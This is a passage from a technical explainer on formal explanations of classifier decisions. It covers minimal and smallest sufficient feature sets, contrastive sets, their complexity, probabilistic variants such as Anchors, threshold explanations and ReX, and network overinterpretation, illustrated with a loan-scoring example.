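Ignatiev and colleagues find a minimal sufficient set with a short loop. It starts with all the features, which are always sufficient together, and goes through them in some order. It drops the current feature if the remaining ones are still sufficient, and otherwise keeps it for good.

For the loan, testing a set only requires adding up its points and comparing the total with 4. The two runs below go through the features in opposite orders.

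| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings: 7 points without it, drop | Steady income: 5 points without it, drop |
| 2 | Long employment: 5 points without it, drop | No defaults: 3 points without it, keep |
| 3 | No defaults: 3 points without it, keep | Long employment: 3 points without it, keep |
| 4 | Steady income: 2 points without it, keep | Savings: 4 points without it, drop |
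| Result | Steady income, no defaults | No defaults, long employment |

Both results are correct. They share only one feature, and the second leaves out income, which had the highest LIME and SHAP values.

*On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) proves that a single pass is enough. Adding features to a strictly sufficient set never breaks the guarantee. So if the set was insufficient without some feature at step 2, it is still insufficient without that feature after the loop has dropped others. With n features, the loop needs n tests.

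The order matters more for images. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. When the loop tried dropping pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it kept the bottom of the image. When it started with the pixels far from the centre, it kept a more central region. None of the sets for a "1" quite traced the digit. A "1" often fits inside the shape of a "3", so some pixels around it have to stay fixed to rule out a "3". Ignatiev and colleagues call the bottom-of-the-image result logically correct but concede it may not satisfy users.

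### Minimal is not the same as smallest

All four of the applicant's minimal sets have two features, so they are also the smallest. If the lender raises the cut-off to 5, then of these, only income with no defaults and income with long employment still pass. The third minimal set is now no defaults, long employment and savings, which scores exactly 5. Dropping any of its features takes the score below 5, so it is minimal, but it is not the smallest. A deletion run that tries removing income first ends with this larger set.

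Ignatiev and colleagues use a different procedure to find a smallest set. It starts by trying the empty set. For each set it tries, the solver looks for a counterexample, an input that has the same values for the features in the set but gets a different decision. Every later set must include at least one of the features that the counterexample changed, and the procedure always tries a smallest set that satisfies this rule for all the counterexamples found so far. With the original cut-off of 4, income alone fails because an applicant with nothing else is refused, so the next set must include one of the other three features. Once each feature has failed on its own, the procedure moves on to pairs and soon finds one that passes. In the worst case, the number of sets it tries grows exponentially with the number of features.

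Finding the smallest set takes more work than finding a minimal set by deletion, and the result often has only slightly fewer features. On a breast cancer dataset with nine features, the minimal sets from deletion had 5.15 features on average and the smallest sets had 4.86. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the averages were 11.42 and 9.39.

### Relevant and necessary features

When a decision has many minimal sufficient sets, any one of them can be misleading. One remedy is to report which features are "relevant", meaning they belong to at least one minimal sufficient set, and which are "necessary", meaning they belong to every one. All four of the applicant's features are relevant, but none is necessary, because income is missing from one set and each of the others is missing from at least two.

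*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) illustrates relevant and necessary features with a decision tree that recommends films. For one film, length and rating form a minimal sufficient set, and so do length and year. Length is therefore necessary, while rating and year are relevant but not necessary.

A feature is necessary exactly when all the others together are insufficient, which means that changing this feature alone can change the decision. For a yes-or-no feature, one extra run of the model is enough to check this, even if the model is a large neural network. The LIME example showed that dropping any one of the applicant's features still leaves an approval, so none of them is necessary. Relevance is harder to check in general, because a feature may be relevant only through a set that is difficult to find. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an efficient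 test of relevance for decision trees.

Changing the value of one necessary yes-or-no feature always changes the decision, but changing two at once may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that says yes if Z is true and X and Y are either both true or both false. When all three are true, all three are necessary. If X and Y both become false, the answer is still yes, but for a completely different reason.

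### Contrastive sets and hitting sets

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that anyone with the full list of minimal sufficient sets can derive all the contrastive sets (the minimal sets of features that can change the decision), and vice versa. The contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, where a hitting set of a collection is a set that shares at least one member with every set in the collection.

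For the loan, the sets to hit are income with each of the other three features, and no defaults with long employment. A hitting set that includes income already hits the first three, so it needs only one more feature, either no defaults or long employment. A hitting set without income must include all three of the other features. The contrastive sets are therefore:

- Steady income and no defaults. Without them, the applicant scores 3.
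- Steady income and long employment. Without them, the applicant also scores 3.
- No defaults, long employment and savings. Without them, only the 3 points for income are left.

Income and savings together are not a contrastive set, because an applicant without them still scores 4. The pair of income and no defaults is on both lists, because the two are enough for approval by themselves and losing both leads to a refusal.

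The duality follows from which features are free to vary. If a set of fixed features misses some contrastive set entirely, every feature in that contrastive set can vary, so the decision can change and the fixed set is not sufficient. If the fixed set includes at least one feature from every contrastive set, the free features never include a whole contrastive set, so the decision can't change. Ignatiev and colleagues took the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis and used it to build what they describe as the first algorithm for listing abductive explanations.

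A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features changes the decision. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) give a stronger guarantee by also specifying the new values and the features that must stay the same. For example, a refused applicant whose only asset is savings has a score of 1, and a steady income would raise it to 4. The full advice is to get a steady income and keep the savings, and the lender will then approve the loan however the other features change.

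### How hard the sets are to compute

The difficulty of finding a sufficient set depends mainly on how hard it is to check whether a given set is sufficient. For a linear model, the check takes a single sum, which gives the score when every free feature takes its worst value. A smallest set is also easy to find. Features are fixed in order of how much the score could drop if they were free, until the remaining features can no longer change the decision. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) adds an algorithm that lists the minimal sets, taking at most polynomial time between one set and the next.

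Cooper and Marques-Silva point out that the same check works for any model whose score never falls when a feature's value rises. Running the model once with the free features at their lowest values shows whether an approval holds. For a decision tree, the check is whether the fixed values rule out the path to every leaf with a different label. The deletion algorithm is fast for any model that can be checked quickly.

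Ensembles combine the votes of many models, so a counterexample has to work against enough of them at once. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares ensembles with their component models. The table combines its results with those for neural networks in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. "Fast" means the time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. No known algorithm is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still.

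| Model | Check a given set | Find a smallest sufficient set | Find a smallest contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete | Fast |
| Ensemble of trees or of linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Computing explanations for an ensemble stays hard even if each member has a small fixed size. If the ensemble has only a few trees, several kinds of explanation become fast to compute. With linear models, two members are enough to make the problems hard, although each model is easy to explain alone.

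Approvals and refusals by the same classifier can also differ in how hard they are to explain. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one rule on a list. Verifying a sufficient set for a refusal means checking, rule by rule, that its values break every rule. For an approval, one has to show that every way of filling in the other features satisfies some rule, though not necessarily the same one each time. Cooper and Marques-Silva show that finding a minimal sufficient set is fast for refusals but, unless P = NP, not for approvals.

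These are worst-case results, and solvers often do much better. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained the decisions of networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. The better of their two solver types usually found a minimal set in a fraction of a second. Smallest sets were harder to find, and on three of the datasets neither solver type could explain every input within half an hour. For the 784-pixel digit images, finding a minimal set took about 53 seconds on average, and no run found a smallest set within an hour.

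The 2026 experiments in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* covered 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. For boosted trees with 50 trees per class, finding a minimal sufficient set took 1.5 seconds on average, and the median set had eight features. The neural networks had two hidden layers and at most 1,121 parameters, whereas language models have billions. For these networks, finding a contrastive set for a prediction and then a sufficient set for the changed input took 0.31 seconds on average.

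The sufficient sets for those networks were longer, with a median of 15 features, but the median contrastive set had one feature for both kinds of model. A feature that forms a contrastive set by itself is necessary, so at least half of these predictions had a necessary feature. For those predictions, naming the necessary feature might be more useful than listing the sufficient set.

### Impossible inputs

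A strict guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man or someone with more years of employment than years of life. Cooper and Marques-Silva show how to restrict it to possible inputs. In their example, doctors may prescribe a medicine to anyone with flu except pregnant women. Bob, a man with flu, gets the medicine. Having flu and not being pregnant is a minimal sufficient set for that decision. If the guarantee covers only possible inputs, having flu and being a man is also a minimal sufficient set.

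The second set is a correct guarantee, but it includes sex, which the rule does not use. Conditional Shapley values have a similar drawback, since they can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Ruling out impossible inputs can make sufficient sets smaller, but the sets then depend on which inputs are possible as well as on the model.

### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

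Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid the search by training a network to produce a sufficient set along with each decision. An extra output assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the set contains the features whose numbers reach a chosen threshold. During training, the network runs twice on each example, first on the whole input and then on a version that keeps only the features in the set and replaces the rest.

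Training minimises three losses at once:

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred penalises wrong labels. L_faith penalises a second run whose output differs from the first decision. L_card is the sum of the extra outputs, so it penalises large sets. Without this term, the network could always achieve sufficiency by choosing every feature. The constants λ and ξ set the balance between the three terms.

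The replacement values can come from a fixed baseline or from random samples. The method approximates the guarantee over a whole range of values by running an adversarial attack, which searches for small changes to the free features that would flip the decision. The attack can miss such a change, so training makes sufficiency likely but doesn't prove it. In tests on images and text, Bassan and colleagues found that the networks produced concise sets much faster than search methods did, with similar accuracy on the original task. The method can't explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

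### Accepting a small chance of error

Strictly sufficient sets are often too large to be useful. Ignatiev and colleagues' minimal sets in 2018 contained about 60% of the features on average, and about 64% of the pixels for the digit images. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) explains why the problem is especially bad for images. A patch designed to change the label can often do so from a small region of the image. A strictly sufficient set must leave no room for such a patch, so it covers much of the image even when the object is small.

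Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe a loan approval where an explanation that guarantees the decision might need six conditions, including citizenship and account age. By comparison, 98% of applicants with an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30% might be approved. Most people would probably prefer the explanation with two conditions, as long as they are also told that the other 2% of these applicants are not approved.

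Wäldchen and colleagues call a set S δ-relevant if

P(decision(z) = decision(x) | z matches x on S) ≥ δ

where z is a random input and δ is the required probability. With δ = 1 and every input possible, this is the strict definition again. In the running example, suppose that each feature outside the set is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

| Fixed features | Probability of approval | Average score |
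|---|---|---|
| None | 9/16 | 4 |
| Savings | 5/8 | 4.5 |
| No defaults, or long employment | 3/4 | 5 |
| Savings with either of those two | 3/4 | 5.5 |
| Steady income | 7/8 | 5.5 |
| Any of the four strict sets | 1 | 6 or 6.5 |

Income alone leads to approval with probability 7/8, or 0.875, because the lender refuses only if the other three features are all absent. So it passes if δ is 0.85 and fails if δ is 0.95. At 0.85 there are two minimal sets, income alone, and no defaults together with long employment. At 0.95, only the four strict sets are left. At 0.5, even the empty set passes, so a low δ can produce an empty explanation.

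The probability also depends on the population. If 90% of applicants have no defaults and the other two features remain at 1/2, the chance that an applicant with a steady income lacks all three other features is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. A steady income alone then leads to approval with probability 0.975, which meets the 0.95 threshold, although neither the classifier nor the applicant has changed.

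Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, in general, no practical method can decide exactly whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists. There are many candidate sets, and for each one the algorithm has to count how many ways of filling in the other features keep the decision. Random sampling makes the counting manageable unless the true probability is very close to δ, but finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set even roughly as small as the smallest one.

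### Using the average score instead

The probability that the decision stays the same doesn't reflect how far the score is from the cut-off, so *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* looks for the set of at most k features that gives the highest average score. Among equally good sets, it picks the one whose values are most common in the data. It estimates the probabilities with a model of the data, so the samples resemble real inputs, and this model also makes the averages quick to compute.

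For the loan with k = 1, this picks income. With k = 2, it picks income with either no defaults or long employment, since both pairs average 6.5. But a high average score does not always mean a high probability of approval. Income alone and savings with no defaults both average 5.5, but the probability of approval is 7/8 for the first and 3/4 for the second. With nothing fixed, the average is exactly 4, which reaches the cut-off, although the lender refuses 7 out of 16 applicants.

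The average does give a lower limit on the probability. Let p be the probability of approval, T the cut-off, and U the highest score possible with the set fixed. Approved inputs score at most U and refused ones less than T, so the average is at most p · U + (1 − p) · T. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (average − T) / (U − T)

For income, the limit is (5.5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.375. The true probability is 0.875, so the limit is correct but not very informative here.

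### When an extra fact lowers the probability

In the loan example, fixing another of the applicant's features never lowers the probability of approval, because every feature the applicant has adds points or leaves the score unchanged. Suppose the lender also subtracts 1 point for another outstanding loan, and the applicant has one. The applicant now scores 7 and still gets the loan. With only income fixed, half of the possible applicants have no other loan, and 7/8 of them are approved. Of the half with another loan, 6/8 are approved, so the overall probability of approval is 13/16, or about 0.81. Fixing the other loan as well lowers it to 0.75. Income alone therefore meets a threshold of δ = 0.8, but adding another true fact about the applicant drops the probability below it.

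This undermines the deletion algorithm, which assumes that adding features to a set never makes it worse. Suppose the current set contains income, which has to stay, and two other features, A and B. Among applicants with the same income, the lender approves 75% of those who match on both A and B, 50% of those who match on only one, and everyone who matches on neither. All four combinations are equally common.

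- With income, A and B fixed, the probability is 75%.
- With income and either A or B fixed, it is (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5%.
- With income alone fixed, it is (75 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 68.75%.

If δ is 65%, the algorithm can't drop A or B, so it stops with three features, even though income alone would have passed. Confirming that a probabilistic set is minimal may therefore require checking all its subsets, not just those with one feature fewer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that finding a minimal probabilistic set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, where a minimal strict set can be found quickly.

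The paper also shows that this problem does not arise for explanations of a model as a whole, where the probability is averaged over all inputs. Fixing one more feature can lower the probability for a particular applicant, but it never lowers the average. Deletion therefore finds a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

### Anchors

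Anchors is the best-known method for finding probabilistic sets. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had created LIME, published it in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "steady income and no defaults", and that nearly always leads to the same decision among similar inputs. Two numbers describe it:

- **Precision** is the probability that an input satisfying the rule gets the same decision. It must reach a threshold that the user chooses.
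- **Coverage** is the probability that an input satisfies the rule at all.

Anchors looks for a rule with high coverage among those that are precise enough. If every feature is present half the time, "steady income" has a precision of 7/8 and a coverage of 1/2, while "steady income and no defaults" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. Anchors therefore favours the first rule at a precision threshold of 0.85 but excludes it at 0.95. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that, in this setting, the rule with the highest coverage is the one with the fewest conditions.

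Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds conditions rather than removing them. It tries each possible condition and estimates the precision of the resulting rule by running the classifier on random inputs that satisfy it. It keeps a few of the most precise candidates and extends each by another condition, until it finds rules that meet a precision threshold. In the loan example, no single condition reaches a threshold of 0.95. Income comes closest, and adding any other feature brings the precision to 1.

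To save runs, Anchors takes more samples where it is still unclear which candidates are best, and it accepts a rule only when there is enough statistical confidence that the rule's precision reaches the threshold. This can take many samples when the precision is close to the threshold. For example, it takes roughly 500 samples to be 95% confident that a rule's precision exceeds 0.85 when its true precision is 0.875.

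The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any model, but it can only estimate a rule's precision. The estimate applies to altered copies of the input, which may not resemble the inputs the classifier receives in use. The search keeps only a few candidates at each step, so it can also miss the shortest rule.

### Adding weights to the set

A set of features does not show how strongly each feature counted or in which direction. Koriche and colleagues combine sufficiency-based explanation with feature attribution in a weighted sum of at most k features, which must equal the model's output for the input being explained. In their example, a model offers an applicant a loan at 8% interest. The weighted sum attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

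Koriche and colleagues judge a weighted sum in much the same way as a probabilistic set. A set covers everyone who shares the applicant's values on its features, while a weighted sum covers everyone who gets the same total as the applicant. The explanation is good if the model gives those people nearly the same output. For neural networks, finding the best weights is as hard as finding the best set, so they minimise a simpler measure, the average gap between the weighted sum and the model on random inputs near the original. In their tests, the model's outputs for the people covered were closer to the applicant's with their explanations than with LIME's. LIME's sums also failed to reproduce the model's output for the input being explained.

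## Threshold explanations: parts of a text or image that keep the score high

The strictly sufficient sets for handwritten digits covered about 64% of each image, because the decision had to survive every possible change to the other pixels. A threshold explanation only has to work against one background. A set of features S passes if the score reaches the cut-off T on x_S, the input with everything outside S masked:

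f(x_S) ≥ T

Explanations of this kind can be very small, and each test takes a single run of any model that outputs a score.

Carter and colleagues look for a whole collection of these sufficient input subsets for each decision. The sets in a collection can't overlap, and they have to meet three conditions:

- Each set reaches the cut-off on its own.
- No smaller part of a set reaches the cut-off.
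- Masking all the sets at once brings the score below the cut-off.

The last condition means that the features outside the collection could not have produced the decision by themselves. If the score reaches the cut-off even with every feature masked, the method returns no sets. The decision is then a kind of default and is hard to attribute to any one feature.

### Masking one feature at a time

A long text has too many subsets to test them all, so Carter and colleagues use backward selection. At each step, the algorithm tries masking each remaining feature, then masks the one whose removal leaves the highest score. Once everything is masked, it restores the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the cut-off. The restored features form the first set. The algorithm keeps that set masked and repeats the process on the other features, stopping when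 they can no longer reach the cut-off.

For the loan applicant and a cut-off of 4, the algorithm masks savings first because this leaves the most points, 7. Long employment and no defaults are now tied. Suppose the algorithm masks employment next, leaving 5 points, then no defaults, leaving 3, and finally income. It then restores the features in reverse order. Income alone scores 3, and income and no defaults together score 5, which is above the cut-off, so these two features form the first set. Employment and savings together score only 3, so there is no second set.

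Another collection, which pairs income with savings and no defaults with employment, meets all three conditions. Each pair scores exactly 4. The algorithm misses this collection because it pairs income with a stronger feature than necessary. The number of sets the algorithm returns is therefore not a reliable count of the separate reasons for a decision.

Masking can raise a neural network's score as well as lower it, so the algorithm masks everything before it builds a set. For one image of a handwritten 9, the score fell below the cut-off of 0.7 and later rose back above it with far fewer pixels left. Stopping at the first fall would have produced a needlessly large set. For the same reason, the sets are only approximately minimal. Removing any one feature from a set takes the score below the cut-off, but removing several at once might not.

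With n features, finding one set takes about n²/2 runs of the model. For a text of 200 words, that is 20,100 runs, although many can be done in parallel.

When the score is a weighted sum, the first set is the top of the attribution list, cut off where the total reaches T. Other models can combine features in ways that an attribution list does not show. For example, the OR and AND classifiers had identical Shapley values, but backward selection returns two sets of one feature each for OR and a single set of both features for AND.

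### Comparison with LIME and integrated gradients

If attributions identify the features that matter most, the top few should be enough to reach the cut-off. Carter and colleagues tested this on a neural network that predicts aroma ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of beer reviews. They set the cut-off at 0.85. Besides using backward selection, they ranked the words of each review by LIME, by the drop in score when each word alone is masked, and by integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value.

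For each of the other methods, they first kept only as many top-ranked words as backward selection had needed. The scores were much lower and often missed the cut-off. They then added words from each ranking until the score passed the cut-off. The table shows how much of the text each ranking needed, including for two other networks that predict ratings of appearance and palate.

| Ranking | Aroma, median | Aroma, longest | Appearance, median | Palate, median |
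|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Masking each word alone | 5.1% | 18.3% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% |

For aroma, LIME and integrated gradients needed nearly twice as many words as backward selection, and in the worst cases they needed most of the review. The gaps were much smaller for appearance and palate.

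The comparison is also not quite even. LIME estimated its coefficients by deleting words, whereas the test replaced them with an average word embedding, and Carter and colleagues found that deletion changes the score more. For integrated gradients, they ignored the signs of the attributions, so a word that lowered the score could rank as high as one that raised it. Masking each word alone has neither problem, and it came much closer to backward selection. These choices, rather than attribution in general, probably explain some of the gap.

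In the same paper, Carter and colleagues tested the methods on DNA, where biologists already know many of the patterns that proteins bind to. They trained 422 networks, each to predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of 101 DNA bases, and explained the top 10% of each network's predictions. Backward selection again gave shorter sets than integrated gradients when both had to reach the cut-off, and higher scores than the other methods at equal length. Its sets also matched the known binding patterns in a public database significantly better than the other methods' sets.

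For some beer reviews, a person had marked the sentences that describe the aroma. With only those sentences as input, the network's score often changed enough to alter the decision. An explanation that highlighted the marked sentences would have looked convincing, but it would often have been wrong about which sentences were enough to produce the network's decision.

### The cut-off changes the explanation

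The attributions for the loan score are 3, 2, 2 and 1 wherever the lender puts the cut-off. The minimal sets are different at every cut-off from 3 to 8:

| Cut-off | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| 3 | Income alone; any two of the other three features |
| 4 | Income with any one other feature; no defaults with employment |
| 5 | Income with no defaults; income with employment; the three features other than income |
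| 6 | Income with any two other features |
| 7 | Income, no defaults and employment |
| 8 | All four features |

Income is enough by itself at 3 and necessary from 6 upwards.

Attributions for the decision, unlike those for the score, can depend on the cut-off. The Shapley values for the approval are the same at cut-offs of 4 and 5, although the minimal sets are different. At a cut-off of 6, income's value rises from 5/12 to 1/2, and the other features get 1/6 each.

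The obvious choice of T is the classifier's own cut-off. For images, researchers often choose a much higher one, such as 0.9 or 0.99, to explain why the network is so confident. But those numbers don't mean the same thing for every network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) rescaled the scores of three image networks to better match how often the networks were right. Such rescaling doesn't change any labels, but at a cut-off of 0.99, the average explanation for one network, VGG16, grew from 2.2% of the image to 8.3%. These two averages cover very different sets of images, because 9,048 of the 10,000 test images reached the cut-off before the rescaling and only 23 did afterwards. For the other two networks, the averages rose from 2.4% to 2.9% and from 2.5% to 3.5%. The size of a threshold explanation therefore means little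 without knowing the cut-off and how the network's scores are scaled.

### Guaranteeing a minimum score

A cut-off on the score can also be combined with a guarantee over all inputs. Chagas and colleagues define the minimum confidence threshold of a set as the worst score among all inputs that match it, meaning the lowest score for a positive decision and the highest for a negative one. An ordinary abductive explanation only requires this worst score to be on the right side of the decision's cut-off.

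They illustrate the problem with two iris flowers that have the same petal length and width. The model gives one flower a 2% probability of not being *Iris setosa* and the other 49%, so it labels both *setosa*. The petal measurements are a correct abductive explanation for both labels, but someone who reads them as the explanation for the first flower could easily assume that all flowers with those measurements are clear cases.

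The user's minimum for a confidence-aware explanation can't exceed the model's confidence in the input itself, because the input always matches its own explanation. To find the explanation, Chagas and colleagues use the usual deletion loop, but with a solver that computes the worst score at each step. A single pass is still enough because fixing another feature can never lower the worst score, although revealing another feature of a masked input can lower that input's score.

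In tests on boosted trees, the ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the explained input. The confidence-aware explanations consistently guaranteed more and were only modestly longer. In the loan example, the two kinds of cut-off test agree because an absent feature is also the worst case, so the sets in the table above guarantee their minimum scores for every possible applicant.

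### A causal definition for images

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, connect sufficient sets to causes. They start from Halpern's general definition of explanation, which always refers to a set of situations that someone considers possible. For a classifier, the situations are images. Roughly, some pixels and their values explain a label if three things are true:

- Every image under consideration gets the label once those pixels have those values.
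- In every such image that already has the values and the label, at least one of the pixels is part of a cause of the label. A cause is a minimal set of pixel values that would have to change for the label to change.
- No smaller set of pixels would do.

Chockler and Halpern prove that the condition about causes holds if changing one pixel does not alter the others and some change to the image would alter the label. Under those assumptions, an explanation is a minimal sufficient set for the images under consideration.

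They use an election to show why the exact wording matters. Three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote. Under Halpern's definition, each vote explains the victory on its own. An earlier adaptation of the definition to classifiers would accept only the three votes together, which they consider counterintuitive. Similarly, a cat's ears and nose might be one explanation for the label "cat", and its tail and hind paws might be another.

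The choice of images matters most when the label means that something is absent. Tumours are so rare in the general population that a classifier would find no tumour in almost any brain scan, so a single pixel could count as a nearly sufficient explanation of that label. Chockler and Halpern propose considering only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring a probability very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. A simpler explanation could be a net of healthy pixels with gaps too small to contain a tumour. Methods that start by ranking pixels can't produce such explanations, because a tumour could be anywhere and no pixel is more important than the rest.

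### ReX

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes ReX, a tool built on this definition. ReX considers partly masked copies of the original image. Strictly, an explanation should preserve the label however much of the rest of the image is masked, but ReX tests only the copy with all of the rest masked. The results can differ because revealing more of an image sometimes changes a network's label.

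Computing exact explanations is intractable for images of normal size, so ReX first ranks the pixels by their responsibility for the label:

r = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other pixels that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. In the loan example, masking "no defaults" leaves the applicant with 6 points, and masking income as well leaves 3, which means a refusal. For income, k is therefore 1 and the responsibility is 1/2. The responsibility is also 1/2 for "no defaults" and employment. Savings only make a difference once both of those are masked, so their responsibility is 1/3. In this example, a feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive set that contains it.

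To estimate the responsibilities in an image, ReX divides it into four random sections and runs the classifier with different combinations of them masked. It subdivides the responsible sections in the same way until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four are equally responsible. The result depends on where the first divisions fall, so by default ReX averages over 20 random starts. It then adds pixels to a fully masked image in order of responsibility, and stops when the classifier gives the original label. The resulting set is sufficient by construction but may contain unnecessary pixels.

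In the preprint of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) compared ReX with eight other tools. They added pixels in the order each tool ranked them until the classifier gave the original label again. The table shows the average share of the image that six of the tools needed on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Two of the classifiers are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image. The third is a vision transformer, which treats the image as a sequence of patches.

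| Tool | ResNet50 (convolutional) | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's internal gradients) | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE (averages over random maskings) | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

ReX needed the fewest pixels for all three networks. This is partly because ReX is designed to find small sufficient sets of pixels, which is what the comparison measures, while the other tools are designed to rank pixels. All the tools ran on their default settings, so KernelSHAP's very poor result may reflect too few samples for so many pixels rather than a weakness of Shapley values.

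ReX's advantage is less consistent on other measures in the preprint. On one dataset with human-drawn outlines of the objects, 64% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and 30% for LIME. On another, ReX had 62%, behind Grad-CAM with 67% and LIME with 65%. ReX did well on photographs with an added patch that hid part of the scene without changing the label. About 97% of the pixels in its explanations were outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME.

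These sizes are not comparable with those from a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.99, because ReX only requires the original label to have the highest score, and with 1,000 classes the highest score can be fairly low.

### Networks that need almost none of the image

A small explanation is useful if it shows something recognisable, such as an ear or a wheel. In their overinterpretation paper, Carter and colleagues found that many small explanations show nothing a person would recognise. They say a network "overinterprets" an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in a part that means nothing to people.

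Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. At a cut-off of 0.99, the average threshold explanation contained about 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, depending on the network, or roughly 25 pixels out of 1,024.

Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of the pixels in every image, choosing the ones that backward selection masked last, and set the rest to the average colour. Three kinds of network, all trained on whole images, classified these sparse images almost as accurately as the originals. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, the same networks did no better than guessing. They also trained new networks on the sparse images alone.

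| Network | Whole images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

People did far worse. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible, and 68.2% with 50% visible. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and people are right about 94% of the time on whole images from this collection. The gap is too wide for the small number of participants to matter much.

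ImageNet photographs have about 89,000 pixels at the size used here, so finding one set by ordinary backward selection would take some 4 billion runs. Carter and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that uses gradients to choose 100 pixels to mask at each step. At a cut-off of 0.9, the average explanation for the Inception v3 network covered 9.1% of the image, often away from the object. The selected pixels traced the plate and the table in a photograph of a pizza, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light.

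In many ImageNet photographs, the selected pixels clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on backgrounds. Some of this pattern may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also favoured the edges, but the slower version did so only for ResNet20. There, pixels clustered at the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties, and they moved towards the centre when it broke ties at random.

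The pixels selected for one network were rarely enough for another network to classify the image correctly. One ResNet18 classified its own sparse CIFAR-10 images with 94.8% accuracy. On the same images, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point had 25.8% accuracy, a ResNet20 had 29.2%, and a VGG16 had 27.5%.

### A flaw in the network, or an effect of masking?

Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned real but meaningless statistical patterns in the photographs. The pixels are unaltered parts of ordinary images, and an equal number of random pixels does not work. New networks trained on them can do well on unseen test images. The poor transfer would mean that the photographs contain many such patterns and that each network happens to learn different ones. A network that relies on them could fail on photographs from another source. Carter and colleagues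 compare this to a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside moles they already suspected.

The explanations for wrong labels were smaller than those for correct labels at every cut-off, which further supports their view. The networks were less confident when they were wrong, which would normally make the explanations larger, so confidence doesn't account for the difference.

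Masking may also create the effect. The networks were never trained on images that were 95% blank, and their scores on such images may be a poor guide to how they treat normal ones. Backward selection tries over 500,000 masked versions of a CIFAR-10 image as it removes every pixel, keeping the version with the highest score at each step. A search that thorough could find combinations of pixels that trigger a high score by accident. The networks were slightly more confident in the selected 5% than in the whole images. Accidental high scores would also explain the poor transfer, since there is no reason for the same accident to recur in another network.

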